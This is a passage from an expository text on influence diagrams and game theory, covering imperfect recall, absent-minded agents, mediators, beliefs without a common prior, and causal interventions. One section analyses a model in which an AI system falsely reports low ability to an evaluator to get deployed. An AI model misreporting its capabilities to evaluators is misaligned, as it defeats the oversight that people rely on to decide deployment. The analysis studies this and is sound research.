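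| Decisions | Information links | Situations the last rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 400 | about 550 billion |

### Remembering only the present

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) drops the no-forgetting assumption. In its limited-memory influence diagrams, a decision's parents are exactly the variables the decision maker knows and takes into account when making it. If a variable has no link to the decision, the decision maker has forgotten it or never knew it.

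In one example, a pig breeder sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. The test detects 80% of ill pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The injection lowers a healthy pig's monthly risk of falling ill from 20% to 10% and raises an ill pig's chance of recovery from 10% to 50%.

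A breeder who keeps full records can expect 729 kroner from the best strategy. Under it, the breeder treats the pig in the second month only if both tests so far were positive, and in the third month if the latest test was positive or the first two both were. A breeder who knows only the pig's age and latest test result can expect 727 kroner by never treating in the first month and treating after a positive test in the other two. In this example, forgetting costs only 2 kroner and reduces the number of information links from nine to three.

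People also design systems to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified models of poker in which a player forgets unimportant parts of the past, which made room for a more detailed description of the present. Privacy is another reason. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious error has to judge how skilled the driver is, but may not be allowed to store information about them.

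### Improving one rule at a time

To solve a limited-memory diagram, Lauritzen and Nilsson start with any set of rules and improve them one by one. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) divides each update into three steps:

1. Remove the current rule for one decision.
2. Find the best rule for that decision, given all the others.
3. Put the new rule in place of the old one.

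No update can lower the expected utility, and there are only finitely many pure rules, so the process eventually stops. For the pig, Lauritzen and Nilsson start by treating at random each month, which gives an expected 644 kroner. Updating the third month's rule raises this to 667, updating the second month's raises it to 690, and updating the first month's raises it to 727, which no change to a single month's rule can improve.

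The result is a local optimum, meaning that changing one rule cannot improve it, but changing several at once might. The breeder has only 64 combinations of pure rules, so Lauritzen and Nilsson could check that 727 is the best possible. They also give a check that works when there are too many combinations to list. If the breeder also knew the pig's true health, the test result and the treatment from the previous month, the problem would be easy to solve, and the best strategy would be worth 732. Extra information cannot hurt a single decision maker, so no strategy without it can be worth more than 732.

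A problem with two decisions shows how the method can fail. A commuter parks in a garage or an open lot in the morning. In the evening she has forgotten which, and has to choose where to look first. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Look in the garage | Look in the lot |
|---|---|---|
| Park in the garage | 10 | 0 |
| Park in the lot | −6 | 6 |

If she starts with random rules and updates the evening rule first, looking in the garage is worth (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 and looking in the lot is worth (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. She decides to look in the lot, and then to park there too, for a payoff of 6. Changing only the morning rule would then give 0 and changing only the evening rule would give −6, so the method stops, even though using the garage both times is worth 10. If she had updated the morning rule first, she would have found the better plan.

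If we add an information link from the morning decision to the evening one, the best evening rule is to look wherever she parked, whatever her morning rule is. Given that rule, she chooses the garage and gets 10. The link makes the best plan easy to find but doesn't increase its value.

Some decisions have a rule that is best whatever rules the other decisions follow. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that a decision has such a rule if the decision and its parents d-separate the utilities it affects from all the other decisions and their parents. The solver finds this rule, turns the decision into a chance node and looks for another decision of the same kind. If this works for every decision, the diagram is soluble and the final strategy is optimal. The starting rules must give every option some probability, since otherwise the solver could choose a poor rule for a situation that the starting rules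 never produce.

In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013; first published in 2000), Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that every ordinary influence diagram is soluble once it includes all the links implied by perfect recall. The last decision then has all earlier decisions and observations among its parents, so the solver can start there and work backwards.

Outside the soluble cases, a local optimum can be far from the best strategy. In *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Nilsson and Höhle (2005) tested a simulated robot that has ten steps to reach a goal in a maze and bases each move only on whether it currently senses walls around it. They updated the robot's decision rules in 500 random orders. In the hardest maze, with perfect sensors and movement, one of the resulting strategies reached the goal only 45.5% of the time, although the best strategy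 always reaches it.

Nilsson and Höhle had more success with simulated annealing, which gives inferior moves some probability in the early rounds so that the search can escape a local optimum. Across three mazes and four types of robot, the robots reached the goal an average of 90.6% of the time with simulated annealing, compared with 87.6% with the random orders.

Other methods search for the true optimum. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) compares partial combinations of rules and discards any that cannot lead to a better result than another. This method found exact solutions to some problems with as many as 10^64 strategies. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (2023) still updates one rule at a time, but uses the results to help a general-purpose optimiser.

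### Not knowing whether one has already acted

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. The commuter is forgetful because she knows in the evening that she parked her car but has forgotten where. An absent-minded decision maker cannot tell whether they have acted at all.

An ordinary influence diagram represents forgetful and absent-minded agents the same way, as two decision nodes with no information link between them. A mechanised graph distinguishes them by adding a node for each decision rule. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision. An absent-minded agent cannot tell the decisions apart and must use the same rule for both, so a single rule node has arrows to both decisions. Each arrow represents a separate random draw from the rule, so the agent may still choose differently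 the second time.

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches either one cannot remember whether there was an earlier one. In the version Fox and colleagues use, the payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for driving past both.

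With a pure policy, the driver either takes the first exit and gets 0 or takes neither and gets 1. If the driver instead leaves at each exit with probability p, the expected payoff is

p × 0 + (1 − p)p × 4 + (1 − p)² × 1 = 1 + 2p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver needs to act differently at the two exits but cannot tell them apart. Fox and colleagues prove that if an agent is not absent-minded, even if it is forgetful, some pure policy does at least as well as any random one when the other players' policies are fixed.

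Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the driver's plan can conflict with what seems best on the road. Suppose the driver cannot randomise and plans to take neither exit. On reaching an exit, the driver is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 from taking neither exit. But a driver who reasons this way leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

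Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. In their approach, the driver controls only the choice at the current exit and takes the behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose the plan is to leave with probability 1/3. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so at any exit the chance that it is the first is 3/5. The two options are then worth the same:

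- leaving now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- driving on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The driver therefore has no reason to abandon the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) also describes an approach in which the driver assumes that a new choice would apply at both exits. Under this assumption too, the driver has no reason to abandon the best plan. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* rejects the set-up and argues that modelers can and should describe such problems without putting two decisions from the same course of play into one information set.

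A player can be absent-minded without having a faulty memory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones and cannot contact its designers during the day. The designers want to learn which content people like, but all the copies follow the same rule. If the rule is pure, every user sees the same content and the designers learn very little, so a randomised rule is better.

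### A game with no equilibrium

Forgetting has more serious consequences when there is an opponent. In a version of matching pennies from Fox and colleagues, Bob has to submit heads or tails in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves differ, he loses automatically. Otherwise, Alice wins if her coin matches his and Bob wins if it does not. The payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

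| | Bob: heads twice | Bob: tails twice | Bob: two different moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Alice: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Bob randomises separately each time, choosing heads with probability p in advance and q on the day. The game then has no equilibrium:

1. If Alice always shows the same side, Bob's best reply is to choose the other side twice, and Alice then wants to switch. In any equilibrium, Alice must therefore randomise.
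2. Alice is willing to randomise only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. This means pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so q = 1 − p.
3. Bob's moves then differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. When they agree, he wins and loses equally often, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2.
4. But Bob could get at least 0 by choosing twice the side that Alice shows less often (or either side, if she shows both equally often). His policy is therefore not a best reply.

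Bob can solve this problem by tossing one fair coin at the start and using the result for both moves. His moves then always agree, and if Alice also tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing policy. A **mixed policy** chooses once at random among pure policies, while a **behavioural policy** randomises separately at each decision.

With mixed policies, every multi-agent influence diagram has at least one equilibrium, even when players forget. A mixed policy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the policies it chooses between, so if playing heads twice and playing tails twice are both best replies, choosing one of them at random is also a best reply. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists depends on this property. Behavioural policies lack it when a player forgets, because randomising separately at each decision can produce a combination, such as heads then tails, that neither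 original policy allows.

In the diagram, Bob's coin toss is a new node with arrows into both of his decisions. These arrows give Bob some memory, since he must still know on the day how the coin landed. For this reason, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues do not allow mixed policies in their analysis of forgetful players. Mixed policies can also be much larger than behavioural ones. For a yes-or-no decision with three two-valued observations, a behavioural rule needs eight probabilities, while a mixed policy is a distribution over 2^8 = 256 pure rules.

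Mixed policies do not help the absent-minded driver. By tossing a coin before the journey, the driver can only choose between leaving at the first exit and never leaving, so the expected payoff is still at most 1. If only mixed policies are allowed, never leaving counts as an equilibrium, although a behavioural policy could give 4/3.

### Forgetting what does not matter

Perfect recall guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies, but a weaker condition is enough. An agent has **sufficient recall** if the arrows between its own rules in the mechanised graph do not form a cycle. If all agents have sufficient recall and none is absent-minded, the game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies.

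Bob lacks sufficient recall because his best move in advance and his best rule for the day depend on each other. A robot that always sees its exact position in a maze has sufficient recall even if it forgets how it got there. Its position contains all the information about the past that matters, so its best rule at each step depends only on its rules for later steps.

If the dependencies between the decision rules of *all* the agents form no cycle, the game has sufficient information, and Fox and colleagues prove that it has an equilibrium in pure policies. In their example, a driverless taxi pays a penalty if a passenger refuses a ride before the taxi has met its quota of journeys. The taxi decides whether to offer a discount, and the passenger sees the price but does not know whether the taxi has met its quota. The quota does not affect her payoff, so her best rule does not depend on the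 taxi's. The taxi's rule depends on hers, but a dependence in only one direction does not form a cycle.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The forgetful commuter lacks sufficient recall, but still has a best plan because she has no opponent.

### Adding a mediator

A mediator can coordinate several players the way Bob's coin coordinates the decisions of one player. The mediator draws a pure policy for each player from a known joint distribution and recommends that policy to the player. The distribution is a **correlated equilibrium** if no player can gain by ignoring their recommendation while the others follow theirs.

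The two taxis again choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, with the same payoffs, but now neither can see where the other goes. If they randomise separately, in equilibrium each chooses the expensive hotel with probability 4/5 and gets 2.6 on average. If a mediator instead tosses a coin to decide which taxi goes where, each gets (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 on average. Neither gains by disobeying, because it would end up at the same hotel as the other and get at most 2.

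The diagram represents the mediator as a chance node, with an arrow to every decision if the recommendations are public. If they are private, the arrows pass through extra nodes that show each player only their own recommendation. Public recommendations can produce any average of the ordinary equilibrium payoffs, while private ones can produce payoffs outside that range because each player is unsure what the others have been told.

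The timing of the recommendations can matter too. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring game in which Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. She knows her temperament and sends Bob one of two signals, which cost her nothing. Bob sees the signal and decides whether to hire her:

| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a hard-working Alice | 4 | 10 |
| Hire a lazy Alice | 6 | 0 |
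| Reject Alice | 0 | 6 |

Bob does better by hiring Alice than by rejecting her only if the chance that she works hard is above 60%. Without a mediator, Alice cannot use the signals to convince him, because if one signal were more likely to get her the job, she would send it whatever her temperament. Bob therefore never hires her, and the payoffs are 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob.

An ordinary correlated equilibrium does not change this, because the mediator gives Alice her whole policy at once. Even when she is lazy, she knows which signal she would send if she were hard-working, and she can copy it.

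Now suppose the mediator gives each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision. It picks one of the two signals at random as a password. It tells a hard-working Alice to send the password and gives a lazy Alice a signal chosen at random. It then tells Bob to hire her only if she sent the password. A hard-working Alice always sends it and a lazy one does so half the time, so two thirds of those who send it are hard-working. Hiring someone who sends it is worth 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.67 to Bob, which is more than 6. Anyone who sends the other signal must be lazy, so Bob rejects them.

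Alice's expected payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 6 = 3.5 and Bob's is 1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 6 = 6.5, so both do better than before. Fox and colleagues call this a MAID correlated equilibrium, where MAID stands for multi-agent influence diagram. It works only if a lazy Alice cannot get the recommendation meant for a hard-working Alice, so the mediator needs a way to tell whether Alice is lazy or hard-working that Bob does not have.

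### Teams as one forgetful player

Members of a team may have the same goal but be unable to share everything they know. A member who acts without knowing what another saw or did is like a single person who has forgotten it, so *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (2005) represents such a team as one rational individual with imperfect recall.

Mauá and colleagues describe a team game in which players in separate rooms take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one. The players cannot see the urn or one another's choices. The urn holds at most two balls, and trying to remove one from an empty urn puts two in. The team wins if the urn is empty at the end.

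Suppose two participants both know that an urn starts empty. The team wins if the first adds a ball and the second removes it. If the plan is instead for the first to remove and the second to add, the urn ends up with two balls. Neither participant can fix this alone, because the urn still ends up with two balls if only the first changes, and with one if only the second changes. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* calls a plan stable if changing a single decision cannot improve it, and extends the idea to sets of decisions that change together. In this example, changing both decisions gives the winning plan.

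Communication can also help a team a great deal. If the urn is equally likely to start empty or with two balls, and nobody knows which, no plan wins more than half the time. If the first participant can see the urn, the team can always win. The first participant adds a ball if the urn is empty and removes one if it holds two, so one ball is left either way, and the second participant removes it.

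A team that faces an opponent may also need to randomise together. If two teammates who could not talk during the game made Bob's two moves in matching pennies, they could toss a coin beforehand and both use the result. A mixed policy is more natural for such a team than for a forgetful individual, because the teammates only have to remember what they agreed.

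## Players with different beliefs about the game

Every player so far, even a forgetful one, has known the game's diagram. In the hiring game, the worker knows what the firm gains from each kind of hire, and the firm knows that the worker knows this. Game theorists usually assume that the diagram is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. Players may be unable to see some variables, as the firm cannot see temperament, but they agree on the arrows, payoffs and probabilities.

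### Types and the common prior

In Bonanno's example, a claimant demands money from a supposed debtor and threatens to sue. A tough claimant will sue anyone who refuses to pay, while a soft one will drop the matter. The debtor does not know which type the claimant is, and so does not know the claimant's payoffs. Suppose the claim is for 100 and a lawsuit would cost the debtor 250. The debtor should pay if the chance that the claimant is tough is above 40%.

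Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, points out that analyzing a game whose players are unsure of each other's payoffs seems to lead to an infinite regress. Each player's choice can depend on what they believe about the other's payoffs, on what they think the other believes about theirs, on what they think the other thinks they believe, and so on.

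Harsanyi's solution is to give each player a type, which includes everything the player knows privately about their own payoffs and beliefs. A lottery at the start of the game draws the types, and each player sees only their own. If everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, the result is an ordinary game with some hidden chance events. A multi-agent influence diagram can represent it with a chance node for each player's type and an information link from that node to the player's decisions.

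For example, suppose the debtor may have found out that the claimant is tough. Bonanno has an abstract example whose probabilities fit this case:

| Claimant | Does the debtor know the claimant's type? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | Yes | 1/2 |
| Tough | No | 1/4 |
| Soft | No | 1/4 |

A tough claimant believes there is a (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 chance that the debtor is informed. An uninformed debtor believes there is a 1/2 chance that the claimant is tough, and should therefore pay. Each player's beliefs about the other's beliefs follow from the same three numbers. For instance, the uninformed debtor believes there is a 1/2 chance of facing a claimant who thinks the debtor is informed with probability 2/3.

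The diagram does not show which row of the table is real, and it needs a plan for every type, including types that a player knows are not real. In another of Bonanno's examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 34 minus their total output. The first firm's cost is 6 per unit. The second firm's cost is 9, but the first firm thinks it is 3 with probability 2/3. In equilibrium, the first firm produces 9 units and the second produces 8, whereas they would produce about 10.3 and 7.3 if both knew the true cost. To find this equilibrium, one must work out that a low-cost second firm would produce 11 units, because the first firm is partly reacting to that possibility even though no such firm exists.

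### Beliefs with no common source

The lottery's distribution is a common prior, and Harsanyi's conversion works only if one distribution could have produced every player's beliefs. Players with a common prior can disagree only if they have different information. If two farmers have seen the same evidence, but one thinks the chance of rain is 80% and the other thinks it is 50%, no single lottery can produce both beliefs.

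Harsanyi reports a suggestion by Reinhard Selten that avoids this problem by treating each type as a separate player with its own beliefs. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) describes another method, due to Roger Myerson, that changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the first farmer, who puts the chance of rain at 80%, can plant a crop that gains 10 if it rains and loses 20 if it does not. Planting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the modeler lowers the chance of rain to 50%, raises the gain to 16 and reduces the loss to 8, planting is still worth 4. Rescaling all the farmer's payoffs this way leaves the farmer's choices unchanged, but a reader can no longer tell from the model whether the farmer expects rain or just profits more from it.

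### Several diagrams in one network

Gal and Pfeffer's network of influence diagrams represents beliefs separately from payoffs. The network is made up of blocks, and each block is a multi-agent influence diagram describing one way of seeing the game. A special chance node in a block gives one agent's probabilities for which block another agent is using to make a decision. Blocks may refer to each other in a cycle, which represents reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think".

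In one example, Alice manages a baseball team and decides whether a runner should try to steal a base. Bob manages the other team and decides whether to order a "pitch out", a throw that makes it easier to catch the runner. The runner may be fast or slow. When Alice's team is ahead, the paper's payoffs and probabilities give Alice these expected payoffs, and Bob gets the opposite:

| | Pitch out | Normal pitch |
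|---|---|---|
| Steal with a fast runner | 42 | 72 |
| Steal with a slow runner | −26 | −4 |
| Don't steal | 10 | 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice should steal only if she thinks the runner is fast. Bob is certain that the runner is slow but believes there is an 80% chance that Alice thinks the runner is fast. A pitch out is then worth 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 to him and a normal pitch is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so he should order the pitch out. Gal and Pfeffer print the opposite choice for Bob, which does not follow from their payoffs. If Alice in fact knows that the runner is slow, she does not steal and Bob loses 10.

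This example cannot have a common prior, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming one. Under a common prior, a situation in which Alice is certain of something false has probability zero, but Bob gives such a situation a probability of 80%.

One can convert any network into a single multi-agent influence diagram by copying the variables for each block and, where necessary, for each agent. The two formats can therefore express the same games, but Gal and Pfeffer note that the single diagram no longer separates the world from the agents' ideas about it. They also find that a network never needs to be much larger than a game written out with Harsanyi's types, and can be exponentially smaller. A network is also easier to read because it separates things that a type combines, such as a poker player's cards and their opinion of how often the opponent bluffs.

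Gal and Pfeffer tested a network on repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program that studies past moves predicts that Alice will play rock. The network includes these levels of reasoning:

1. Alice follows the prediction and plays rock.
2. Bob expects this and plays paper.
3. Alice expects that and plays scissors.
4. Bob expects that and plays rock.
5. Alice expects that and plays paper.

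Alice's three levels already cover all three moves, so the network needs no more levels. Bob assigns a probability to each of her levels and updates it as the match goes on. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, paper wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.3, which makes it his best move.

The network beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition, playing ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. A player who follows the equilibrium by choosing at random would only break even on average. But Gal and Pfeffer had weakened the opponents by letting them use only the last 100 rounds (the network used four) and by stopping the competition's winner from switching to random play when it was losing. The experiment therefore shows that the network can learn how an opponent reasons, but not that it would have won the original competition.

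### Advising one player

Someone who needs advice for only one player can use a simpler format. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) describes interactive influence diagrams, which add a model node to one agent's ordinary influence diagram. The model node lists the models the other agent might be using, with a probability for each. Solving each model predicts what the other agent would do, and a "policy link" passes these predictions to a chance node for that agent's action. The result is an ordinary influence diagram with one decision maker.

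Each model on the list can be an interactive influence diagram too, with its own model node one level down. The nesting has to stop at a model of an agent who does not reason about anyone else's reasoning. The 2011 paper *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* takes a similar approach to planning over time. It assumes that agents can neither see nor directly change each other's models, so they have to learn about those models from what they observe.

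When the agents act repeatedly, the list of models can grow quickly because the other agent's beliefs may change differently after each of its actions and observations. According to *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014), each step can multiply the number of models by the number of actions times the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, ten models can become 60 after one step and 77,760 after five.

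Adversarial risk analysis, a method from decision analysis, also advises one player. That player's influence diagram represents the opponent's choice as a chance node, and the player finds the probabilities of each choice by analysing the opponent's decision problem. The player does not know the opponent's payoffs or beliefs, so the player assigns probabilities to those as well.

Suppose a company can protect its website at a cost of 55. A successful attack costs the company 100, and attacks succeed 20% of the time with protection and 80% without. An attacker sees whether the site has protection and pays 10 to attack. The company does not know what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The calculation is:

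| | Attack is worthwhile if success is worth more than | Chance of an attack | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 50 | 50% | 55 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 65 |
| No protection | 12.5 | 87.5% | 0.875 × 0.8 × 100 = 70 |

The company should buy the protection. If it had ignored the attacker's reaction and used the 87.5% figure in both cases, protection would have seemed to cost 72.5, and the company would not have bought it.

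In more complicated problems, the analyst draws many sets of payoffs and beliefs for the opponent at random, solves the opponent's problem for each set, and counts how often each choice is best. This method requires neither a common prior nor an equilibrium. But if the attacker could not see the protection, the attacker's choice would depend on a guess about the company, and the company would need probabilities for that guess too. This brings back Harsanyi's regress, which the analyst has to stop at some level by assigning probabilities directly.

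### A diagram for every belief

Foxabbott and colleagues describe all the players' beliefs together without assuming a common prior. Their incomplete-information diagram consists of a set of **subjective diagrams**, one of which is the true one. Each subjective diagram S contains:

- a multi-agent influence diagram
- for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S over all the subjective diagrams in the set

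An agent's beliefs are therefore about entire situations, which include the other agents' beliefs. The distributions must satisfy a **coherence condition**, which requires agents to know their own beliefs:

P_i^S(all S′ in which agent i's beliefs are P_i^S) = 1

An agent may be wrong about the game and about everyone else, but cannot be uncertain about what it believes.

In the main example, an AI system has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability otherwise. It knows its ability and reports it as high or low, and an evaluator then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The evaluator is testing for honesty and can see the true ability. It gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

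The system thinks that it is taking a different test. In its subjective diagram, there is no information link from ability to the evaluator's decision, and the evaluator gets 1 for deploying a system with low ability and −5 for deploying one with high ability. Two subjective diagrams are enough to describe the whole situation:

| | Evaluator is certain of | AI system is certain of |
|---|---|---|
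| True diagram | True diagram | Mistaken diagram |
| Mistaken diagram | Mistaken diagram | Mistaken diagram |

The evaluator is right about everything, including the system's mistake. The system thinks that everyone agrees with it.

If the evaluator could see only the report and deployed the system only after a report of low ability, the system would do best by always reporting low ability. In reality, the evaluator deploys it only if the report is true. The system's average payoffs are:

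| The system's policy | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |
| Always report low ability | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The system therefore chooses the policy that is worse for it. The evaluator also does worse, getting 0.9 on average instead of 1, because it rejects the systems with high ability.

This outcome is not an equilibrium of either diagram alone. In the true diagram, the system would gain by switching to honesty. In the mistaken diagram, the evaluator cannot check reports against the true ability.

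The players' beliefs also have no common prior. The system is certain of the mistaken diagram in both rows, so a common prior would have to give the true diagram a probability of zero, but the evaluator is certain of the true diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs with a common prior have measure zero among all possible beliefs. As with unfaithful Bayesian networks, this result describes beliefs chosen at random. Players who have learned from the same evidence may well come closer to agreement.

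Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their format is equivalent to a collection of game trees in which the players may have different beliefs about which tree is real. They convert each diagram or tree separately and copy the beliefs across. As with ordinary diagrams, the conversion preserves the players' expected utilities. The equivalence takes the players' beliefs as given. Without a common prior, no earlier lottery could have produced those beliefs.

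### Why Nash equilibrium allows too much

A finite incomplete-information diagram has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players have perfect recall. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives a condition on beliefs under which more general games without a common prior also have equilibria. Foxabbott and colleagues object that these equilibria can be unreasonable, because each player has to respond well to the others' policies but need not expect the others to be rational.

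A policy in their format includes a rule for each situation in every subjective diagram, even diagrams the player is certain are false. The evaluator's expected utility does not depend on its rule for the mistaken diagram, so any rule is optimal there. But the system bases its choice on that rule.

In one Nash equilibrium, the evaluator would act at random in the mistaken diagram, and the system always reports low ability because its report seems to make no difference. But the system thinks the evaluator believes the mistaken diagram. In that diagram, if every system reports low ability, deploying one is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the evaluator, so a rational evaluator would always deploy it. The system therefore expects the evaluator to act irrationally given the beliefs the system attributes to it.

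The same loophole allows a stranger equilibrium, in which the evaluator's rule for the mistaken diagram is to deploy only systems that report high ability. The system's best response is always to report high ability. The real evaluator then rejects it 90% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

### Repeated best response

Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut off the hierarchy of beliefs at a finite depth. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, agents have beliefs about diagrams of depth k − 1 or lower. The solution method finds each agent's best policy at the bottom level, replaces the agent's beliefs with that policy, and repeats this one level up.

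For the evaluation, they use three levels and assume that the system thinks the evaluator expects honest reports:

1. In the system's picture of the evaluator's reasoning, the evaluator trusts the report and deploys the system only if it reports low ability.
2. The system's best response is always to report low ability.
3. The real evaluator foresees this, sees the true ability, and deploys the system only if the report is true.

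This gives the system 0.8, and every choice is a best response to the player's beliefs. The method also requires players to be "open-minded", meaning that whatever they might observe must be possible in some diagram to which they give positive probability. Otherwise, they would have no basis for choosing a rule for an observation they considered impossible.

However, the answer can depend on the assumption at the bottom. Suppose the system instead thinks the evaluator expects random reports. The evaluator would then treat the reports as uninformative, and deploying would be worth 0.4 to it after either report. The system would expect the evaluator to deploy it whatever it reported, so honesty and lying would seem equally good to the system, and the method would no longer predict which it chooses.

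Foxabbott and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete-information diagram is not itself a probabilistic graphical model, because no single graph represents the whole structure. One can use d-separation within each subjective diagram, for example to see that the evaluator in the mistaken diagram learns about ability only from the report. But d-separation cannot show how a change in the system's beliefs about the evaluator would affect the real evaluator's choice; finding that out requires working through the levels of belief. Gal and Pfeffer's networks avoid this limitation because one can convert them into a single diagram and apply d-separation to that.

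## Interventions, commitments and predictions

Hearing the smoke alarm raises the probability of burnt toast from 0.1 to 0.53. Pressing the alarm's test button makes the same sound, but the probability of burnt toast should stay at 0.1. We can use a Bayesian network to update probabilities after an observation, but the results may be wrong when we change something ourselves.

### Seeing and doing

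The alarm example has two valid networks, one with arrows from toast and steam into the alarm and one with the alarm first. No observation can distinguish them, but only the first correctly predicts the effect of pressing the test button.

We write do(alarm = on) for an intervention that switches the alarm on from outside. To find its effect, we delete the arrows into the alarm, fix its value and leave every other table as it was:

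P(toast, steam | do(alarm = on)) = P(toast) × P(steam)

In general, the distribution after an intervention on a set of variables is the product of P(x | parents of x) over all the *other* variables. A **causal Bayesian network** is a Bayesian network for which this rule is correct for every intervention. The network with the alarm first is valid but not causal, because it has no arrows into the alarm to delete, so the rule wrongly gives 0.53 for burnt toast.

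An intervention can also replace a variable's table instead of fixing its value. Hammond and colleagues call this a soft intervention. It may change the variable's parents too, as when someone rewires the alarm so that it also responds to an open window.

Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Suppose the alarm sounded. Would it have sounded if there had been no steam? The standard method has three steps:

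1. Update the probabilities of the background causes. Given the alarm, the toast is burnt with probability 0.53.
2. Intervene to remove the steam.
3. Calculate the result. The alarm now sounds only if the toast is burnt, so the answer is 0.53.

A causal Bayesian network cannot always answer such questions. Suppose the neighbour complains with probability 0.9 after an alarm and 0.05 otherwise, and that today the alarm sounded and she complained. The probability that she would have complained without the alarm depends on how the two responses are related. If the 5% of days on which she would complain without an alarm all fall among the 90% on which she would complain after one, the probability is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. If they fall among the other 10%, it is zero. Both cases fit the same conditional probability table. To choose between them we need a structural causal model, in which each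 variable is a fixed function of its parents and a random background term.

### Which arrows of an influence diagram are causal?

Influence diagrams fall between these levels. Choosing an option is an intervention, so the tables for whatever a decision affects must describe what would happen under each choice. But arrows between chance nodes may represent only association.

For the oil wildcatter, reversing the arrow from oil to the test result does not change the expected profit of any drilling rule. But the direction matters if the seller of the site bribes the laboratory to report a positive result. The model with the original arrow correctly keeps the chance of oil at 40% and the expected profit from drilling at 10, while the reversed model wrongly raises them to 73% and 59.1.

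Hammond and colleagues define a **causal game** as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the players choose. This definition excludes the reversed oil diagram but not the original.

### Before or after the players choose their rules

In a game, the effect of a change also depends on whether the players can adapt to it. A **post-policy** intervention changes a variable after all the players have fixed their decision rules, while a **pre-policy** intervention comes earlier, and the players know about it when they choose those rules. Both kinds may concern the same step of the game, since the difference lies in what the players know.

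Suppose everyone in the hiring game has to go to university. As before, 20% of workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, the firm hires 2/5 of graduates and nobody else. In the other, nobody goes to university, and the firm's unused rule is to hire graduates with some probability q of at most 1/5. The chance that a graduate gets a job after the change is:

| Equilibrium before the change | Firm has already fixed its rule | Firm knows beforehand |
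|---|---|---|
| Some workers go to university | 2/5 | 0 |
| Nobody goes to university | q, between 0 and 1/5 | 0 |

In the first column of results, the firm applies its old rule to a new group of graduates. A third of graduates were hard-working in the first equilibrium, but now only 20% are. The firm's average payoff falls from −0.2 to 2/5 × (−1) + 3/5 × (−0.2) = −0.52. Workers get 5 × 2/5 − 1.8 = 0.2 on average, where 1.8 is the average cost of university.

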